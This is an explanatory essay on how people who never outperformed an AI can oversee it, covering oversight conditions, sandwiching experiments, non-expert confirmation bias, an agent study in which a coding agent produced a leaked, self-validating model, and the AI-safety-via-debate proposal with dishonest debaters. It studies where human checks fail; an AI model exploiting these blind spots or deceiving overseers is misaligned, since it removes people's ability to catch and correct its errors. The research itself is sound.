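# Human oversight of AI by people who have never outperformed it

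## What oversight asks of a person who was never ahead of the AI

Human oversight of AI means that one or more people supervise an AI system and can change what it does or undo its effects. Overseers include a radiologist who reads an AI-written scan report before it reaches the patient and a control-room operator who can halt a driverless car. Lawmakers and companies rely on overseers as a safeguard, and the European Union's AI Act requires them for the uses it classes as high-risk.

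Early thinking about human oversight came from workplaces where the supervisor had once done the job by hand. Bainbridge (1983), writing about industrial control, said automation leaves a human operator two tasks, monitoring whether the system works correctly and, if it does not, calling in someone more experienced or taking over. *Ironies of automation* (2020), a later commentary on Bainbridge's paper, points out that the paper assumes people used to do every task a machine now does, while many of today's systems were "born automated". The people who oversee those systems have no old skill to lose. According to *Ironies of Automation*, an anonymous summary of the same paper, Bainbridge already saw the resulting difficulty: if a computer decides faster and more accurately than a person, that person cannot meaningfully check its decisions in real time and has "an impossible task".

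The same position now arises in work that people have always done. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange, 2025) cites medical imaging, where some systems detect diseases such as cancer earlier and more precisely than doctors, and financial trading, where algorithms process data faster than any trader can. Lange's evidence dates from 2024 or earlier, when a yearly survey of the field still listed competition mathematics as a weakness of AI. That is no longer true, and AI systems now prove theorems that specialists had failed to prove for decades. Someone who enters such a field today may never do its central task better than the machine.

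### The jobs of an overseer and the conditions for doing them well

Overseers notice an AI system's errors, decide what its goals should be, and stop or correct it. Of these tasks, only noticing errors often requires an epistemic advantage, meaning that the overseer knows or judges the matter being checked better than the system does. A patient who knows no oncology can still decide whether a few more months of life are worth the side effects. A factory worker who doesn't understand robotics can still see a robot arm swinging towards a colleague and hit the stop button. Some errors, such as a program crash, are just as obvious to a layperson, but a wrong dose or a gap in a long proof is not.

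The division is not complete, though, because the patient's choice is only as good as the forecast of months and side effects. If the AI makes that forecast, an error nobody notices becomes part of the patient's decision.

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) starts from the premise that oversight exists mainly to reduce risk, so an effective overseer is one who can reliably reduce it. The paper derives four conditions for effective oversight from this.

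- Causal power: the overseer can make a real difference to the system or its effects. A broken stop button fails this condition, and so does a workplace that by default ignores what the overseer does.
- Epistemic access: the overseer knows enough about the situation, including what the system is doing, which risks are near, and what each possible intervention would bring about.
- Self-control: the overseer can decide on any available course of action and carry it through. Severe lack of sleep prevents this. So can the job itself, if watching a fleet of autonomous vehicles is so dull that any normal person's mind wanders.
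- Fitting intentions: the overseer wants to reduce the risk. A racist who oversees university admissions and overrides the system whenever it ranks people of colour highly has power, knowledge and self-control, and the oversight still fails.

An overseer is effective if and only if all four conditions hold, to a degree that suits the context. On this account, three of them (causal power, epistemic access and self-control) also make a person morally responsible for an outcome. So an employer who appoints someone without epistemic access gets neither effective oversight nor someone who can fairly be blamed.

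Causal power, self-control and good intentions do not depend on who knows more, so epistemic access is the condition that a person who was never ahead might not meet. Sterz and colleagues require only that the overseer know enough to achieve the purpose of the oversight, and allow for uncertainty or even ignorance about parts of the situation. They say that domain expertise helps, as do training and explanations of the system's outputs, but they do not make expertise a condition. An overseer could therefore know less than the system, provided something else supplies the access.

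Some of the usual aids to oversight cannot help a person who has never outperformed the AI. One remedy for excessive trust is to have people judge a case themselves before they see the AI's output. This helps a physician who has a sound opinion to compare, but an overseer who cannot form one has only a guess to compare with the answer of a system that is nearly always better. Reliability adds to the problem, because when a system rarely fails it is rational to attend to something else, and people then get increasingly used to not checking.

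A wider definition came out of a summer 2025 seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German venue for computer science meetings. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as a deliberate human activity meant to sufficiently reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. One or more people monitor the system's operation and output, and intervene when professional judgment, established criteria or legal provisions indicate that they should. Oversight succeeds if it makes harm less likely and less severe.

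Under this wording, professional judgment is one trigger among several. A clerk can act on a fixed threshold without understanding the output that crossed it. The definition also allows organisations to divide the work among several people, some of whom look at aggregate figures over days or weeks. Someone in that role may notice that complaints have doubled and call for retraining without being able to judge a single output.

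Gaube and colleagues describe three levels of effectiveness, each more demanding than the last. Handover means a person takes over when the system fails or reaches the limit of its competence. Error detection means spotting inadequate behaviour and deciding whether to override it. Synergy means intervening on wrong outputs and trusting right ones well enough that the human and AI together outperform either alone.

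When a system hands over control to someone who cannot do the task, that person can only put it into a safe state, which may not be possible. *Challenges of Human Oversight*, the seminar report by Langer, Dachselt and colleagues, records that the group on autonomous driving asked whether a safe state exists for the vehicle and whether anyone can enforce it unconditionally. A car can often pull over, but a surgical robot has no equivalent option halfway through an operation.

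### What is lost when nobody was ever ahead

A former practitioner can check the system's work by redoing it. An engineer who doubts a computed load, for example, can recalculate it slowly and compare the two figures. Someone who could never do the calculation has only the answer from that system or from another one.

A former practitioner also has experience checking the AI's work against their own judgment. In *Experts*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) takes from Philip Kitcher the term "calibration" for how scientists decide whom to believe. They use their own opinions on a subject to judge a colleague, then use the colleagues who passed to judge others. A radiologist who has caught an image classifier misreading one kind of shadow knows where to look next time. An overseer who has never caught an error cannot tell a flawless system from one whose flaws they can't detect. Trainees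 who work with AI from their first day may never gain this experience, a failure known as never-skilling.

Oversight itself also has to be tested. Suppose a hospital wants to know whether a second AI that criticises diagnoses helps its staff catch mistakes. Langer and colleagues propose measures such as how well overseers detect erroneous outputs, and how the system performs with and without oversight. To compute these, the hospital must know which outputs were wrong. Human experts normally supply that answer key, as they do in sandwiching experiments, where non-experts do the checking and experts mark the result. If no human outperforms the AI, the key has to come from later events, a formal proof checker, or problems built around a known solution. Without a key, nobody can tell whether a method makes overseers more accurate or only more confident.

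### Goldman's novice and two experts

Philosophers studied a version of this problem before AI made it common. Goldman asks how a novice with no opinion on a subject, or none worth relying on, can justifiably choose between two experts who contradict each other. A juror hearing opposing expert witnesses is in this position. The novice may still have five sources of evidence: the experts' arguments, the agreement of other experts, appraisals by people who assess experts (credentials included), signs of self-interest or bias, and the experts' track records.

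How much of this applies to AI is open to dispute. In *On trusting chatbots*, Magnus surveys the strategies people use with familiar sources and argues that chatbots present a new challenge. But the five sources do not all apply equally well to AI.

An expert's argument as a whole gives a novice little to judge by, because most of its statements are what Goldman calls esoteric, meaning that the novice cannot tell whether they are true. Goldman therefore looks to an indirect sign. If one expert rebuts every point and the other leaves objections standing, the novice may infer that the first knows more, without following the substance. But Goldman warns that quick and smooth replies can come from coaching. Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, goes further and expects well-prepared debaters to outshine genuine experts every time unless the experts also debate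 well. Language models can produce fluent rebuttals for either side of most questions, so the indirect sign has little value. A layperson can still check some individual steps, for example by looking up a quotation or redoing a sum.

Agreement among experts counts only so far as they reach their views independently, and Goldman shows why with Bayes' rule. Let X be the event that the first expert asserts a hypothesis H, and Y the event that the second does. Together their assertions multiply the odds on H by

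[P(X | H) / P(X | not H)] × [P(Y | X and H) / P(Y | X and not H)].

If the second expert is just as likely to agree with the first when H is false as when it is true, the second fraction equals 1 and the agreement adds no evidence. If each expert asserts H in 90% of the cases where it is true and in 10% of those where it is false, one expert's assertion multiplies the odds of H by 9. Two independent assertions multiply them by 81, but if the second expert always repeats the first, the two together multiply them by only 9.

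In *When experts disagree*, Coady denies that the principle behind this holds in general and says that Goldman's proof rests on an illegitimate assumption. The dispute hardly matters for exact copies of one model run on the same input with no randomness, since the second copy repeats the first whether or not the first is right. Different models are a harder case, because when their developers have used much the same text and similar methods, an overseer has no good way to tell how independent the models' answers are.

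Appraisals and credentials also depend on someone knowing the right answers. An AI system's closest equivalent to a diploma is a good result in an outside evaluation, which is informative as long as the evaluators have those answers. Once they don't, the assessor is likely to be another AI, and the overseer has to decide whether to trust it. Levy makes the same complaint about human assessors. Koskinen, in *We Have no Satisfactory Social Epistemology of AI-Based Science*, finds a similar problem among scientists. The accepted account of their trust rests on relationships and networks, but opaque AI now does part of the work by processes no human can fully grasp.

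An expert's interests are often the easiest thing for a novice to find out about. Goldman cites a study of research on cancer drugs in which 38% of reports with nonprofit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5% of those with drug-company sponsors. The commercial interest of an AI system's seller is equally visible. Lange sees it as an advantage that AI systems operate without the social and economic pressures on human experts. But their makers are under plenty of such pressure, and they choose what training rewards. If this biases a model, there is no payment to the model that a novice could discover.

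That leaves track records, which Goldman thinks may be the novice's best evidence, and which carry over best to AI. A statement that only experts can assess at one time may be one that anyone can check later. In 2000, hardly anyone could say whether Santa Fe would see a solar eclipse on 22 April 2130, but on that day anyone there will know. An expert who keeps getting such things right must have some knowledge the novice lacks, and the novice can establish this without becoming an expert. AI makes this easier in one respect, because a tester can put thousands of questions to a model before anyone relies on it, whereas Goldman's juror has no chance to look into the past performance of two witnesses.

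Many outcomes stay hidden. Levy gives the example of a mechanic who fits new brake pads. If they work well, that shows the mechanic can fit brake pads, but not that the old ones needed replacing. Levy also objects more broadly that using any of the five sources to settle a live dispute takes expertise the novice lacks, so people only extend trust they already have. For arguments, agreement and credentials, this objection applies to AI almost unchanged. It is weaker for track records, since Levy grants that some successes are easy to observe, and adds that disputes such records could settle tend not to last. An overseer who was never ahead of the AI can therefore judge it most reliably where results come quickly and anyone can read them. These results cover only the system that produced them, so a new version needs its own track record.

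### Discrimination and deference

In everyday oversight, the overseer often has one AI and no rival expert, and must decide whether to accept the AI's answer. Deference means accepting the answer because the AI gave it. This can be a sensible policy, but an overseer who defers adds no check on the answer.

The value of a check depends on discrimination, which is how much more often an overseer accepts right outputs than wrong ones. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies signal detection theory, which separates sensitivity (the ability to tell wrong outputs from right ones) from response bias (a general tendency to flag outputs). A nervous overseer may flag many outputs but be no more likely to flag wrong ones than right ones.

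If an AI produces 1,000 outputs and 95% are right, an overseer who flags 30% of the 50 wrong ones and 10% of the 950 right ones catches 15 errors and raises 95 false alarms. This overseer accepts 70% of the wrong outputs and 90% of the right ones, a difference of 20 percentage points. Of the 890 outputs accepted, 35 are wrong. The table compares this overseer with one who always defers and one who flags 30% of all outputs at random, then repeats the comparison for an AI that is right 99% of the time.

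| AI accuracy | Overseer | Errors caught | False alarms | Wrong among accepted outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | Always defers | 0 of 50 | 0 | 5.0% of 1,000 |
| 95% | Flags 30% of wrong, 10% of right | 15 of 50 | 95 | 3.9% of 890 |
| 95% | Flags 30% at random | 15 of 50 | 285 | 5.0% of 700 |
| 99% | Always defers | 0 of 10 | 0 | 1.0% of 1,000 |
| 99% | Flags 30% of wrong, 10% of right | 3 of 10 | 99 | 0.8% of 898 |

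The random flagger catches as many errors as the discriminating one but leaves the accepted outputs no better than before. Weak discrimination does help, but how much depends on what happens to the flagged outputs. If the overseer replaces all 110 of them with her own answers, she must be right on at least 95, or 86%, to match the accuracy of accepting every output. With the stronger AI, she must be right on 99 out of 102, or 97%. Someone who has never outperformed the AI will not manage that. If a better check exists, she can send the flagged outputs to it instead. This takes about seven reviews for each error caught with the weaker AI and 34 with the stronger, even though her ability to discriminate is the same.

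These figures give some support to what philosophers call the track-record argument. On this argument, if a source reliably outperforms you, mixing your own reasons with its verdict will tend to make you less accurate, so you should let the verdict replace them. Lange sets out the argument but rejects its conclusion for AI, because opaque systems with a good record can look infallible, and they show no hesitation that would warn a user of a mistake. Lange instead proposes deferring by default except when the question lies outside the domain in which the system has proved itself, there is evidence of bias or recurring errors, a comparably reliable authority disagrees, or the user has reasons that the system plausibly did not consider.

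There is some evidence that people who know less rely on AI more. In *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026), an experiment on AI investment advice, the 152 participants who rated themselves beginners or intermediates moved further towards the AI's advice than the 88 who rated themselves advanced or expert. The comparison was exploratory and relied on self-reported experience. Moving towards the AI's advice is reasonable when the advice is right, but dangerous if people do it at the same rate when the advice is wrong. The EU's data protection supervisor would not count that as effective oversight, a term EDPS (2025) reserves for human involvement with a tangible, positive impact on outcomes.

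Lange's exceptions do give such an overseer something to do. She can compare the case with the system's documented limits, read its error record, and ask a second source. She may even be ahead of the system on particular points. A nurse who saw a rash appear this morning, after the last entry in the patient's file, knows something that a far better diagnostician working from the file does not.

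## Non-experts checking expert-level answers

Some overseers, unlike the nurse, have no fresh observation of their own to compare with the AI's answer. Researchers can measure how well such people tell right answers from wrong ones if they choose a subject on which the participants know less than the AI and someone else knows more than the AI.

### How a sandwiching experiment works

Ajeya Cotra proposed this design in 2021. It is called sandwiching because the AI's ability lies between those of two groups of people. It serves as practice for scalable oversight, the problem of supervising systems that may be better than their supervisors at most of the work. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) sets out the design in detail and reports a first, simplified experiment.

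The experiment could be run on medical advice, an example borrowed from Cotra. The non-experts are people without medical training who want a language model to give only sound advice, and the experts are clinicians. The model has absorbed more medical research than any one clinician, but also outdated studies and uninformed social media posts, and its answers may draw on any of these.

1. The non-experts work with the model by any method they like. They can question it from several angles, keep only the answers it gives consistently, or train it further. They may not ask a clinician or open a medical textbook.
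2. They stop when they are convinced that the advice is good.
3. The clinicians mark the advice, using as their standard what the same model produces under careful expert supervision.
4. If the marks are poor, the researchers revise the method and the non-experts try again.

The experts' marks serve as the answer key because non-experts whom the model has misled stop at step 2 just as satisfied as those who have succeeded. The experts stay out until the end because earlier help would bring in knowledge that nobody will have once the AI is ahead of everyone. Researchers hope to find a method that earns good marks on the first attempt regularly enough that people can keep using it when no expert is left to mark the answers. Using it then would rely on extrapolation, since no sandwiching experiment can test a method on answers beyond its own experts.

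### The first results, from 2022

Bowman and colleagues simplified the design in two ways. Participants could only chat with the model, not retrain it, and multiple-choice questions with an answer key replaced live experts. One set of questions came from MMLU, which is drawn largely from practice exams ranging from high school to professional level. The other came from QuALITY, which tests comprehension of stories of about 5,000 words. Participants had five minutes per QuALITY question, too little to read the story, so they relied on the model to find information in it. The model was a 52-billion-parameter chatbot of that time. Five people worked on each task, answering 100 questions with the model and 100 without.

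| Who answered | MMLU | QuALITY, five minutes |
|---|---|---|
| One person alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model, asked directly | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model, best of 20 chains of reasoning | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| One person with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Four people with the model, weighted vote | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

People using the model performed much better than the model did alone or than they did without it. They reported learning to trust it on single facts and to distrust its arithmetic and long chains of reasoning. Some asked it about each answer option in a separate true-or-false question, clearing the conversation between questions, to check whether its answers were consistent.

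The conditions were easier than a real overseer's because the interface showed the correct answer after every question, so participants could learn which of their tactics worked. Bowman and colleagues also excluded one person from each group because they had scored 84% and 89% without help, too high to count as non-experts. The combined vote was overconfident. On the 84 exam questions where it reached its maximum confidence of 99%, it was right only 81% of the time.

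### Answer if you know, otherwise defer

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) reexamined the transcripts in *Confirmation Bias*. They suggest that part of the gain arose because many participants answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answers to the rest. In 399 attempts at exam questions, participants who ended up right had sent the model 4.5 messages on average, compared with 5.6 for those who ended up wrong. Accuracy was highest when participants had sent no messages. A replication with a stronger model showed the same pattern.

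Some arithmetic shows how far this could go. Suppose a person knows the answer to a share k of the questions, always recognises when she does, and otherwise accepts the model's answer, which is right with probability a. Her accuracy is

k + (1 − k) × a,

which exceeds the model's by k × (1 − a). People alone scored 57.2% on questions with four options, so if they guessed at random whenever they did not know, k was about 0.43. With a at 57.2%, the formula gives about 76%, and the participants scored 75.4%. The close match is partly luck, because the calculation assumes that the model does equally well on questions people know and on those they don't. Still, nobody needs to have exposed an error by questioning the model for a gain of this size to appear.

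The gain also shrinks as models improve. The same person would add about two percentage points to the accuracy of a model that is right 95% of the time. A person who knows none of the answers adds nothing, however accurate the model is.

The transcripts are inconclusive because people probably ask more about harder questions, which would link long conversations to wrong answers even if the conversations helped. The strategy also cannot explain the results on the reading task, where participants had no prior knowledge of the stories but still beat the model by ten points. The number of messages was not linked to accuracy on that task. Participants checked the model's answers by asking it for a quotation, searching the story for it, and reading the passage around it, which requires literacy but no expertise.

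### When the participants know almost nothing

Recchia and colleagues then ran two experiments with questions on contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language, where few people could rely on prior knowledge. Each question had two options, so guessing gives 50% accuracy on average.

In the preliminary experiment, 192 participants answered four questions each. They gave a first answer, averaging 55% correct, and then questioned a version of GPT-3.5 for as long as they liked, with Bowman's tactics as guidance. Half of them first read a single-turn debate, in which the model wrote a short argument for each of the two options. The model alone was right 75% of the time. People who only chatted with it reached 69%, significantly worse than the model, and people who also read the debate reached 73%, which was statistically indistinguishable from the model's accuracy.

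*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), a longer version of the paper, gives enough detail to work out where participants lost accuracy. Each person answered four questions, chosen so that the model's direct answer was wrong on exactly one, or 192 in all. Participants got 72 of those 192 right. Their overall accuracy was 71%, so they must have missed roughly 100 of the 576 questions that the model had right. They sided with the model more often when it was right, but they would still have scored higher by always accepting its direct answer.

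In 20 of the 72 successes, the model switched to arguing for the correct option during the chat. In 40, the participant drew out a contradiction, pieced the answer together from several lines of questioning, or both. Recchia and colleagues warn that looking for contradictions would probably fail against a model that is consistently wrong or competently deceptive. Participants who saw both arguments did better on the questions the model had wrong, but this finding was exploratory, and their overall accuracy was no higher.

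The main experiment gave people more time and an outside source. Its 106 participants, freelancers based in the United Kingdom, answered 48 questions each over several weeks. For every question they

- stated how likely they thought each option,
- read GPT-4's answer with its reasoning, knowing that such answers were correct most of the time but not always,
- stated their probabilities again,
- searched the web for about 20 minutes, without using any generative AI, and
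- gave a final probability.

Half of the participants also received six questions per item, written by GPT-4, that they could research to test the answer. In one Lojban item, participants had to choose the better translation of "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry", and the two options differed in a single word. GPT-4 suggested looking up both words, which anyone with a dictionary can do. Few of the legal and surgical items could be settled by such a simple check.

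GPT-4 answered 75% of the items correctly. Participants who had the research questions ended with 73% correct and those without them with 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Someone who had skipped the research and always accepted GPT-4's answer would have scored slightly higher than either group.

The 20 minutes of searching made people more confident in GPT-4's answer, even when it was wrong. Their confidence rose less in those cases, so searching did help them somewhat to tell right answers from wrong ones. Recchia and colleagues attribute the rise in confidence in wrong answers to confirmation bias, the tendency to seek out and favour information that fits what one already believes. Participants' notes support this explanation. Many had looked for something that contradicted the AI, found nothing, and counted that as evidence for its answer. One, who admitted to not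 understanding the legal question, leaned towards the AI's answer because "more often than not, AI is correct".

Confirming parts of an answer is weak evidence for its conclusion, because a wrong answer can consist mostly of true statements. Suppose every statement in a right answer is true, and nine in ten are true in a wrong one. Finding that one statement is true then multiplies the odds that the answer is right by only 1/0.9, or about 1.1, so a reader who starts at 75% should end at 77%. Finding the false statement, or a rule the answer omits, would be decisive, but a newcomer does not know where to look. GPT-4's suggestions were little help with this. Specialists reviewed its suggestions for the twelve items it had wrong, and judged 39% of them likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer. Even among the suggestions GPT-4 had marked as high priority, the figure was only 55%.

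A comparison group makes the AI's answer look even less useful. Ten people answered the same 48 questions using only web search, without seeing GPT-4's answers. They also averaged 73%, but their scores varied much more, and the best two reached 90% and 88%, higher than all 106 people who had seen the AI's answer. The group was tiny, and Recchia and colleagues did not assign people to it at random. But the pattern is what we would expect if seeing the AI's answer moved both strong and weak participants' scores closer to the AI's own.

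Recchia and colleagues say their null results reveal little about scalable oversight in general, because they tested two simple aids on two-option questions with lay judges. They did not try multi-turn debates. The main experiment could reliably detect an improvement of about eight percentage points, so it might have missed a smaller one, and the research questions were mediocre. The bias may also be weaker where checking is easier or the judges are experts. They ask that future tests include plain deference as a comparison. They knew of no published experiment in which human judges using an oversight method had outperformed judges who simply saw the answer a frontier model had chosen.

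### Questions that a web search does not settle

The people who searched on their own did fairly well in law, surgery and Lojban. GPQA (Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A), a test by Rein and colleagues, comes close to measuring how far a capable outsider can get with a browser and enough time. It consists of 448 four-option questions in biology, physics and chemistry, which specialists wrote so that a search would not turn up the answer. Other specialists in the same field then tried each question, and so did skilled people from outside it, who could use the web without restriction.

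*Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) summarises the scores. Specialists who held or were working towards a doctorate in the field got 65% right, or 74% after discounting mistakes identified in retrospect. The outsiders averaged more than half an hour per question and got 34%. Random guessing gives 25%, so they did about as well as someone who knows one answer in eight and guesses the rest.

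GPQA asked people to answer questions, not to check an AI's answers. But anyone who could reliably check an answer could check all four options and choose the one that passed, so the outsiders' score implies that they could not reliably check these answers. They had no AI explanation to read. One might have helped, although in Recchia's experiment the people who read GPT-4's explanation did no better than those who only searched.

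Models have since far surpassed the specialists. On GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 questions, GPT-4 scored 39% when the test came out. By September 2026, the top score on Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* (2026), a leaderboard from a company that tests models, was 95.45%, or 189 questions. The company no longer runs the test on new models because scores are bunched near the maximum. These scores can't be compared directly with the 65% and 34%, because the Diamond subset contains only questions that the specialists answered correctly and most of the outsiders did not. That selection determines how well people appear to do on it.

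This means that the experts in sandwiching have little advantage left over the model. GPQA already has an answer key, but on a new question of the same difficulty, a specialist grading the model's answer may be wrong more often than the model. In that case, a disagreement between them can't be counted as the model's error.

### What experts did with an agent's work

Multiple-choice questions also leave out much of what overseers now have to check. AI agents deliver whole pieces of work, such as a data analysis with code, charts and conclusions, and the error may lie in a choice that nobody asked about. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026) watched 20 professionals at a large technology company think aloud as they worked through such a case. The group included data scientists, software engineers, product managers and designers. The researchers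 classed eight as experts and twelve as novices, based on self-rated experience with data science.

Each participant had 30 minutes with a coding agent to build a model that predicts which employees will leave the company. The data did not record who had left, and the instructions said so. Without guidance, the agent made a mistake that data scientists call label leakage. It invented a rule for who counts as a leaver, based on columns in the data, and then predicted leavers from the same columns. The model's accuracy was above 90%, but this was meaningless because the model had only recovered the agent's own rule.

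Several of the experts began by exploring the data themselves and breaking the task into parts. They told the agent which method to use and questioned its assumptions when it returned the work. All four people who gave critical guidance at the review stage were experts. Novices more often pasted in the whole brief, let the agent decide, and checked whether the result was complete. One designer used his second and last prompt to ask the agent whether its prototype met all the requirements. His notebook scored full marks for completeness, but afterwards he could not explain how the model worked. Another designer kept reading the output while admitting, "I don't understand it and cannot really pick out issues".

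Experts missed the leakage too. Fifteen of the notebooks contained a trained model, and eleven of those had the leakage. None of the eleven participants who produced them noticed, and four of them were experts. Only two participants spotted or deliberately avoided the problem, both data scientists who had steered the agent closely. Three of the eight experts scored zero on the questions about what they had built, because they had handed nearly everything to the agent. The four critical reviewers got less done because of their care, finishing on average 16% of the required work, compared with 79% for people who reviewed only the surface.

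In a second exercise, without AI, participants looked for errors that the researchers had planted in a written plan and a finished analysis. About 70% objected when the text said that the analysis would leave out everyone who had not adopted the software under study. Nobody noticed that a paragraph interpreted a correlation as negative when the figure next to it was −0.005, which is practically zero. Participants could find the first error by reading a single sentence, but had to compare the text with the number to find the second.

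The study had 20 participants from one company, who were given half an hour for the task, so its findings are leads for further research, as Ma and colleagues say. The experts' advantage was small in the validity of their notebooks (59% against 50%) and larger in understanding (51% against 22%).

### Is checking easier than doing?

Much of the hope for scalable oversight rests on the idea that checking work is easier than producing it. Alignment researchers disagree about whether this is true in general.

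People who argue that checking work is easier than doing it start from ordinary experience. A referee reads a paper in a fraction of the time it took to write, and people pick out useful software that they could never have programmed. Computer science has a precise version of the idea. The class NP contains the yes-or-no problems for which every "yes" answer has a short piece of evidence that a computer can check quickly. Finding a route through 50 cities that is shorter than a given length may take enormous effort, but adding up the distances on a proposed route takes seconds. Most computer scientists believe that some problems in NP are far harder to solve than to check, although nobody has proved it.

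Critics answer that NP, by definition, contains only problems whose solutions are easy to check, so it doesn't show that checking is easy for other problems. They also give an example where checking is harder than producing. Anyone can write a program that eventually stops, such as a single line that prints a word, but no general procedure can decide whether an arbitrary program stops. The producer can use only constructions she understands, while the checker must handle whatever is submitted.

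The defenders reply that a customer need not decide every case. If a contractor delivers a program and the customer can't tell whether it will ever stop running, she can send it back and ask for a simpler one. Checking is also worthwhile even if she misses some faults, because a fair chance of detection deters cheating. Security holes in software may be hard to find, but once somebody has pointed one out, she can easily confirm it by carrying out the attack and seeing whether it works. A second AI could point them out, which is the idea behind assistants built for human raters.

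The critics' main worry still applies. A reviewer has to rule out every vulnerability before declaring software secure, so an adversary needs to hide only one. Buyers also tend to check the qualities they know about. Someone trying a chair in a shop can judge its looks and price, but won't find out how it affects her back until a month later.

Both sides of the debate over whether checking work is easier than doing it usually compare the two for the same person. An expert referee checks a paper quickly partly because she has written papers herself and knows where they go wrong. Someone who has never done the task lacks that knowledge. If she can't do the task at all, checking it could be easier than doing it and still be too hard for her.

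A non-expert can check an expert-level answer when the check only requires her to read, count or try something out. She can add up the distances on a proposed route, type in a password, find a quotation in a story, or look up a word in a Lojban dictionary. With a formal proof checker, she can also check some mathematics she cannot follow, provided she trusts that the formal statement matches the intended claim.

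The objection holds when a correct verdict depends on something missing from the answer. An answer about evidence law may cite three real exceptions to a rule but omit the limit that rules them all out. A newcomer can confirm every citation and become more certain of a wrong conclusion, much as Recchia's participants did. The objection also holds when the work being checked supplies its own test. In Ma's study, the accuracy score looked like an independent check on the model, but it was produced by the same mistake that spoiled the model.

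Sending work back is also harder for a newcomer. An expert returns what is unclear and keeps what is plainly right, but a newcomer finds nearly everything unclear, and what seems right to her may only be well written. If she returns everything she can't follow, she is safe but gets little done. One novice designer in Ma's study did much the same. He spent his half hour asking the agent to explain concepts instead of letting it build, and finished with almost nothing in the notebook.

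## The debate proposal and the arguments neither side can refute

A newcomer who checks an AI's answer on evidence law will probably miss an exception that the answer leaves out. Another AI could point it out if it were rewarded for doing so. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed having two AI systems argue with each other in front of a human judge, who may know far less than either of them. The judge picks the winner, and training rewards each system only for winning.

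### How the game works

Both debaters see the question and state their answers, then take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit. The judge reads the exchange and picks as winner the debater who gave the most true, useful information. Only one can win, so neither gains by going easy on its opponent.

The judge's verdict is the only training signal. A model debates a copy of itself, and training adjusts it to win more often. Since people can't judge millions of debates, Irving and colleagues would train another model to predict the judge's verdicts and use it to decide most debates. After training, users need only the model's opening answer. If false opening answers lose reliably enough during training, the model should learn to open with true ones.

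The plan assumes, as Irving and colleagues put it, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They say that whether this holds in a particular setting is an empirical question. Their example is a debate about where to go on holiday. One debater says Alaska and the other says Bali, which the judge prefers because it sounds warmer. The first debater points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time, and the second replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge might have felt sure after any of these moves, so the debate ends only when one side has nothing left to say that would change her mind. This rule is useful for people like Recchia's participants, who grew more confident in wrong answers as they searched.

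Irving and colleagues also compare debate to the board game Go. A novice can't tell whether a move by AlphaZero, DeepMind's Go program, is good. But if another copy of the program plays the best reply it can find, and the two copies play to the end of the game, the novice can count the points and see who won.

In the paper's one experiment, a simple image classifier judged pictures of handwritten digits from only a few pixels of each. When debaters chose which pixels to reveal, its accuracy rose from 59.4% to 88.9% with six pixels and from 48.2% to 85.2% with four. The debaters could select pixels but not falsify them. Irving and colleagues regard this as essential, because a debate about whether a coin landed heads is useless if the judge never sees the coin.

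### A debate that ends with one number

Another of their examples is a debate about how many prime numbers lie below some limit. Suppose the limit is 16. There are six (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13), but Alice, the dishonest debater, says seven. She has to split the range in half and give a count for each half, and the two counts must add up to seven. Bob picks the half whose count he thinks is wrong, and Alice has to split that half in the same way.

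| Alice's claim | How she splits it | What Bob disputes |
|---|---|---|
| 7 primes from 0 to 15 | 4 from 0 to 7, 3 from 8 to 15 | 8 to 15 |
| 3 primes from 8 to 15 | 1 from 8 to 11, 2 from 12 to 15 | 12 to 15 |
| 2 primes from 12 to 15 | 1 from 12 to 13, 1 from 14 to 15 | 14 to 15 |
| 1 prime from 14 to 15 | 14 is not prime, 15 is prime | 15 |

The judge now only has to decide whether 15 is prime. Since 3 × 5 = 15, Alice loses. She could have put the extra prime somewhere else, but if a total is wrong, the count for at least one half must be wrong too, so Bob can always pick a wrong half. The judge never counts the primes herself and only checks Alice's addition until the last step. Each turn halves the range in dispute, so a debate about the first billion numbers takes 30 turns.

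### The complexity result and what "optimal play" hides

Irving and colleagues generalise the example by replacing the human judge with a polynomial-time program, meaning one whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. If a single AI gives this judge evidence to check, the judge can decide the questions in NP.

A debate lets the same judge decide more questions. With one statement and one reply, Alice wins only if she can find a statement that survives every possible reply. With more turns, she needs a first statement that lets her answer any reply from Bob with another statement that survives whatever he says next, and so on. If the number of turns can also grow polynomially, optimal play lets the judge decide any question in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. These include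 counting primes and working out who wins a game of Go with a limit on the number of moves. Computer scientists believe PSPACE is much larger than NP.

Optimal play means that both debaters always find the best available statement, no matter how much computing this takes. The theorem therefore covers debates that nobody could play this way, such as the prime debate with a limit of 2^200, a 61-digit number. To pick the wrong half, Bob needs to know how many primes each half contains. The fastest method that Irving and colleagues cite would take about 2^100 steps, or about 40,000 years on a machine that performs a billion billion steps a second.

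The theorem also assumes a judge who makes no mistakes, and it does not show that training will find the best strategies. Irving and colleagues call their complexity results analogies and leave the question of how well people judge to experiments.

### Barnes's experiments with human debaters

Beth Barnes, then a researcher at OpenAI, tried the game with people. Pairs of people argued about the answers to physics problems in front of a human judge who did not know the answers. Whenever Barnes found a trick that let a dishonest debater win, she changed the rules to stop it and ran more debates. She discussed her work on debate on the AI alignment podcast AXRP (2021), and Irving, who had hired her, later described the experiments to the careers organisation 80,000 Hours.

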